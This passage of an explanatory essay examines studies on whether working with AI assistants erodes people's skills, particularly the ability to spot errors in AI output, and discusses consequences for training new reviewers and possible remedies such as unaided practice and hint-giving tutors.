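The first trial exaggerates the effect. The team removed people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule excluded 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and fixed it in the second trial by testing everybody before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

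Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial. The rest came from wrong answers. One likely reason is that the other participants had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many in the AI group had not, so these trials partly measure a failure to learn.

In the second trial, 61% of the participants who had AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people who want quick answers may also give up easily.

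How long the effect lasts is unclear. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed, especially if a right answer earns them nothing, but may be as persistent as ever the next morning. Liu and colleagues warn that daily use over months or years could have a much larger effect, but their trials did not test this. A professional reviewer has stronger reasons to keep going than someone earning about three dollars for a short online study.

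### Finding an error is a different skill

These experiments measured whether people could do the task. None measured how many errors people found in AI-written work after a period of using AI, and someone who writes good code may still miss a fault in code that looks tidy.

Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing error-finding. Their quiz separated debugging (finding and explaining faults) from reading code and understanding concepts. The gap between developers with and without AI was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading. A probable cause is that the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. If so, AI may deprive people of the practice they need to check its work. But the faults in the quiz did not come from an AI system, and the researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance.

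Some evidence about experts comes from aviation. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising when an instrument had failed, which is much like noticing a wrong answer from an AI system. The study did not follow the pilots over time, so it cannot show how much their skills had declined.

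To test directly whether working with AI erodes programmers' ability to find faults, an employer could assign some programmers to work with an AI assistant for six months and others to work without one, then ask both groups to review the same code, some of it with known faults, without help. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, each group would have to complete about 390 reviews of faulty code, for example 40 programmers reviewing ten faulty pieces each. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because the same programmer tends to miss similar faults. Six months without an assistant would be expensive, but a company could limit the test to a few teams, or compare people who delegate whole tasks to AI with people who use it only for questions.

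### Skills that people can afford to lose

People can lose some skills without becoming worse reviewers. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, for example, but people don't think bridges are less safe as a result. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact commands of a programming language will matter less as AI tools spread. Their quiz did not ask anyone to write code, because an AI query or a web search can easily correct errors in such details. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes one possible future in which doctors' main skill shifts from memorising facts to checking what AI produces.

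People can probably let a skill lapse safely if they do not need it to recognise a wrong result and can wait when the tool is unavailable. A programmer working on the invoice function can forget the command that turns text into a date, because using the wrong command usually stops the program with an error message. But she needs to remember that French invoices put the day first, because nothing else in the process would reveal that 4 March is wrong.

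This rule is harder to apply to beginners, because they may need one skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues argue that although calculators can do fractions, children who never master them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, programmers may have learned about date formats only by writing date-handling code and getting it wrong. Experts who no longer write such code remember what they learned for a while, but newcomers who never wrote any would have to learn it some other way. Nobody has yet shown which other ways work as well.

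### Where the next reviewers will come from

Today's senior reviewers mostly learned by doing junior work, which employers can now give to AI. Evidence from 2026 on whether employers are hiring fewer beginners is mixed. In August, *No Widespread Displacement* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

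We can't predict the supply of experts from these figures. Young people may find other routes into a profession, and companies may need fewer reviewers if AI makes fewer mistakes. But if companies hired fewer beginners and those beginners also learned less, the losses would compound. Suppose an industry hires 100 beginners a year, of whom 60 become good reviewers. If it hires 80 instead, and only half of them learn the job well, it gets 40 good reviewers, a third fewer. The shortage would take years to appear, because people who learned before AI would still be reviewing the work.

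The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) suggests that endoscopists early in their careers should train both with and without the AI detection tool. In interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists, the researchers found that the less experienced ones tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. This means the doctors most likely to depend on AI were those with the most still to learn. The researchers present the mixed training as a preliminary idea and did not test it.

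Something similar happened at the Polish and Japanese centres, where doctors did many examinations without AI throughout. Detection without AI did not fall in Japan, but it did in Poland, even though nearly half of the examinations there after the tool arrived were done without it. If AI caused the Polish fall, frequent unaided work alone did not prevent it. Unaided work may help more when people get feedback, such as a colleague going over what they missed, but neither study tested that.

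Practice without AI is also difficult to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, about a third of the participants told to work without AI still used it, and about a quarter did after a stricter warning. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. An employer who asks staff to work without the assistant one afternoon a month, but keeps the same deadlines, can expect many of them to use it anyway.

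Changing the tool avoids some of this difficulty and has better evidence behind it. The tutor in the Turkish trial prevented the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will be enough, because people can always switch to a tool that gives them the answer. That is a serious problem for a student at home, but a company can choose which assistant its trainees use and set it to ask them what date 03/04/2026 means on a French invoice before it writes any code.
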